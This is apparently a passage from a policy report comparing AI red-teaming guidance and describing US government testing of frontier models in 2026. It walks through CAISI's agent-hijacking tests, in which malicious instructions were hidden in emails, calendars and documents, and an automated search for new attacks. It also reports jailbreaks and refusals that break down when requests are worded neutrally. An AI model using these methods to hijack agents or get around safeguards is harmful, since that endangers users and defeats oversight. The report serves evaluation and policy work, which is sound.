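In the first phase, the organisation sets up the team, finds the money, decides whether to hire outside specialists and prepares a test environment. It also agrees whom the testers should contact if something goes wrong. In the second phase, the team works out what harm the system could do and then how an attacker might cause it. Testers begin with individual prompts and use what they learn to attack the system as a whole. The last phase covers analysis, reporting, repairs and a follow-up to check the improvements.

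At the bank, the follow-up would have caught the untested repair that the auditor found. Starting with single prompts also makes sense there, because testers could learn which wording the model follows when they type it directly, then hide that wording in a payment.

The guide recommends a first exercise before release, early enough to leave time to fix problems. It also recommends further exercises once the system is in use, both periodically and when circumstances change. Their frequency depends on the system and its risks.

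### Where the guidance agrees and differs

NIST, the EU, the G7, Singapore and Japan all ask for some kind of adversarial testing before release, and none considers that testing sufficient. They differ more on what to test. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the G7 code focus mainly on the most capable models and the harm they could do to society. Singapore and Japan focus on the system people use, which is where a bank is most likely to find problems. NIST's guidance covers both.

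The other main difference is whether developers must have outsiders test their systems. The G7 code calls for independent external testing but does not enforce it. The EU's Code of Practice requires it, with exceptions, and only the EU can fine a developer for failing to test. Elsewhere, external testing is one option among several.

| Source | Red teaming before release | Testing after release | Outside auditors | Legal force |
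|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Suggested, with testers who did not develop the model | Suggested on an ongoing basis, at no fixed interval | Optional | Voluntary |
| EU (models with systemic risk) | Required | Under the Code, reassessment after major changes or incidents, and regular reports on the most capable models | Independent evaluators under the Code, with two exceptions | Binding law; signing the Code is voluntary |
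| G7 | Internal and independent external testing, by methods such as red teaming | Monitoring for weaknesses and misuse, with rewards for outsiders who report them | External testing, but no formal audit | Voluntary |
| Singapore | Tests of the application with adversarial prompts | Continued testing and monitoring, recommended for agents | Optional; pilots matched companies with testing firms | Voluntary |
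| Japan | Recommended, in time for repairs | Recommended periodically and when circumstances change | Optional; outside specialists can join the red team | Voluntary |

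## How does the United States test frontier models in practice?

The US government tests frontier models mostly under voluntary agreements with their developers, and it publishes few of the results. CAISI, a centre within NIST, has done much of this testing. In June 2026, an executive order also gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role.

### Agreements with five developers

The centre announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

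Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run in classified environments.

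By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST does not break down that total by developer or stage. It also doesn't say how long the centre gets with each model, or whether a developer has to wait for the results. One purpose of the agreements is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so if the centre finds a problem, the developer decides how to respond.

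Very little of this work is public. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a joint test with the British institute from late 2024, done before the model's release. But every model evaluation listed since the centre became CAISI in 2025 is of Chinese models that were already out.

In June, Hsiao (2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The centre has since published three assessments of Chinese models, so any such instruction either didn't cover them or didn't last. These assessments include US models' scores for comparison, which makes them the main public source for the centre's results on Claude and GPT models.

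### Three published evaluations

| Model and developer | When the results came out | Benchmarks | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026, after release | Nine, in five fields | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026, a month after release | Capability and safeguard tests | Automated, to hijack agents |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested with the UK | July 2026, after launch but before the weights were due | Hacking tests | None reported |

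In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look good or bad. Two of the nine benchmarks used tasks that are largely hidden from the public. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

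| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Largely private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model roughly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on these two public tests but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the private ones. Contamination could explain part of the difference, but the private benchmarks also test other skills, so the scores can't show whether it does.

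To combine the results, CAISI used the same kind of ability-and-difficulty formula as AI 800-3. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore has better odds than DeepSeek's model by a factor of:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

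CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared to match models only two months old. It cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Attacking GLM-5.2

CAISI examined GLM-5.2 more broadly. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and NIST published the assessment on 17 July. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In its own tests, UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks.

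For the hijacking test, CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained malicious instructions. The testers combined four harmful tasks with three places to hide the instruction. For each combination, they chose the best of 31 publicly known attacks in practice scenarios, then tried it in new ones. None of the attacks hijacked the model.

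Then the testers used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. They ran the search five times and tracked how the success rate rose as the program tried more candidates. This time GLM-5.2 could be hijacked, though it seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US ones. As in the 2025 hijacking experiment, a model that resisted known attacks was still vulnerable to new ones. The search covered only one harmful task and one hiding place, so it can't show how the model would fare across the full range of tasks and hiding places.

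The safeguard test results were also mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build a working attack on a known software flaw. The safeguards apparently respond more to malicious wording than to the work itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

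### Testing Kimi K3 with the UK

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes published preliminary results on 23 July, early enough that Moonshot AI could still have delayed publishing the weights.

Both tests measured how well the model could attack something else, so neither was red teaming. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

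The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The one success shows that the model can complete the attack, at least against a small network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

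The testers had switched off the closed US models' outer safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, to measure the most those models could do. An ordinary customer would therefore get less help with hacking from these models than their scores suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### Testing before a federal agency buys

In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) to test how well models do government office work, which these evaluations don't measure. GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI tools. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work will produce guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret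 benchmarks and do hands-on testing in real federal workflows. The two bodies also plan to write checklists for other agencies.

Suppose a hypothetical agency wants an assistant that summarises disability claims. Model A scores two points higher than model B on a reading benchmark. But when staff test both on 200 old files, they take nine minutes to correct a typical summary from A and six minutes to correct one from B. At 1,000 claims a week, choosing B would save 50 hours of work each week, which the agency could not have learned from the benchmark scores.

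This part of US practice is closest to the bank's situation because it deals with finished tools and the people who use them. The agreement is also meant to speed up adoption, which could pressure agencies to keep the tests short. The centre's publications list includes the announcement but no guidelines from the partnership so far.

### The June 2026 framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a new testing process:

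1. The government develops a classified benchmarking process to measure models' advanced hacking abilities, and sets a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
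4. The developer and the government choose partners who will get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order allows access for up to 30 days before a model is released to selected partners, which may be well before the public gets it, though people often describe this as access 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum. The maximum is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a critic who compared the order with a leaked draft, which allowed 90 days.

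The order is narrower than NIST's guidance because its benchmarking process covers hacking but does not mention biological weapons or models escaping their developers' control. NIST has a small role in the work. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead it, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval before a developer releases a model.

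### The action against Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. But the effect was wider, and Anthropic had to take its two most powerful models off the market, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

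US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the country. These rules are hard to apply to a language model because the controlled information would be in answers it has not yet written. A blog essay from the Harvard Law Review points out that foreign users had at most potential access to such answers, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access doesn't count. The department could have tried to put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the Biden administration rule that would have created a category for model weights.

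Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". It agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to how the government did so here. It also raises the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for trying to restrict military uses of Claude.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", but OpenAI accepted it as the best route to a wider release.

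### Is it licensing?

Critics on both the left and right said the framework was mandatory in practice. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had actually set up involuntary preapproval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. In August, the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

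The other side relies on the order's text and the limits of presidential power. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the order creates no mandatory regime and could not lawfully do so, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. Courts would quickly stop an attempt to require permits without authority from Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the same clause as a firm rejection of licensing, but notes that a future licensing system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

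The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, which would require developers to get permission and penalize them for going ahead without it. But in late June, a developer had good reason to wait for approval rather than ignore a government request, because two of a competitor's models had just disappeared from the market. For those few weeks, "de facto licensing" seems a fair description. Whether it still is depends on how the framework works, and the government has not published it.

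Conner lists open questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share their models with other governments. The answer to the last question could affect the British institute, which also tests US companies' models before release.

### What the government has kept secret

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

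By then, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued several agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in mid-September that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director refused at the end of October to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had made in September. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) counts 30 records, all withheld, partly on national security grounds.

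Keeping part of the process secret is reasonable. Publishing the hacking tasks would risk contamination, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help criminals do the same. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and the order provides for their confidentiality.

Most critics want the rules published, which is different from publishing the test questions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework released. Large companies have seen it, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, so they can't plan for it. The critic of the order's classified details also pointed out that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so they may be unable to read the rules that apply to their work. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump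 admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the lawsuit came with a more serious allegation, that secrecy could conceal favours or political interference with models.

Nobody has shown that this has happened. But the critics are right that national security is a weaker reason for hiding the procedure than for hiding the tasks. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the deadlines and a way to appeal without revealing any test questions. The EU has published both its Code and the rules for how the AI Office can test a model.

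Control of the testing may also be moving closer to the White House. Under the reported plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, one of their two new superiors would be the national cyber director, whose office withheld the records. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason, according to Reuters. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both superiors to help manage the centre. Shorter lines of communication could help when a model is days from release, but they would also give political officials more influence over people whose measurements must be impartial to be useful.

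### How this compares with NIST's own advice

| What NIST advises | Published tests of Chinese models | Tests of unreleased US models |
|---|---|---|
| State the objective first | The GLM-5.2 report lists its aims | The order names hacking ability; the threshold is not public |
| Report methods, uncertainty and limits | Detailed for GLM-5.2, thinner for Kimi K3 | No reports since 2025 on the centre's list |
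| Test again after changes | CAISI went on to evaluate the next version, GLM-5.3 | The agreements allow it, but nobody outside can tell how often it happens |

The GLM-5.2 assessment follows much of the reporting advice in the draft AI 800-2. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, recorded the settings and the limits on each task, and reproduced two of the developer's scores to check for mistakes. It disclosed that its mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. It also gave a margin of error for nearly every result.

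Even so, readers have to be careful when they compare reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the assessment of that model and 24% in the Kimi K3 results a week later. CAISI doesn't explain the difference, which doesn't change the ranking but is larger than the first report's margin of error of 0.9 points.

The public has almost no test results to compare for US models. The centre is not required to publish them, because NIST's advice on reporting is voluntary and much of it is still in draft. Once a model is on sale, the centre could publish a short summary of each test's objective, methods and main limits, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

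The gap is most obvious for repeat testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that evaluation science needs "more than isolated research or one-off testing", and the 2026 agreements allow assessments after release. When Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July, a retest could have shown whether the security problem that worried the government was gone. The centre may have done one, but its list of publications doesn't include it.
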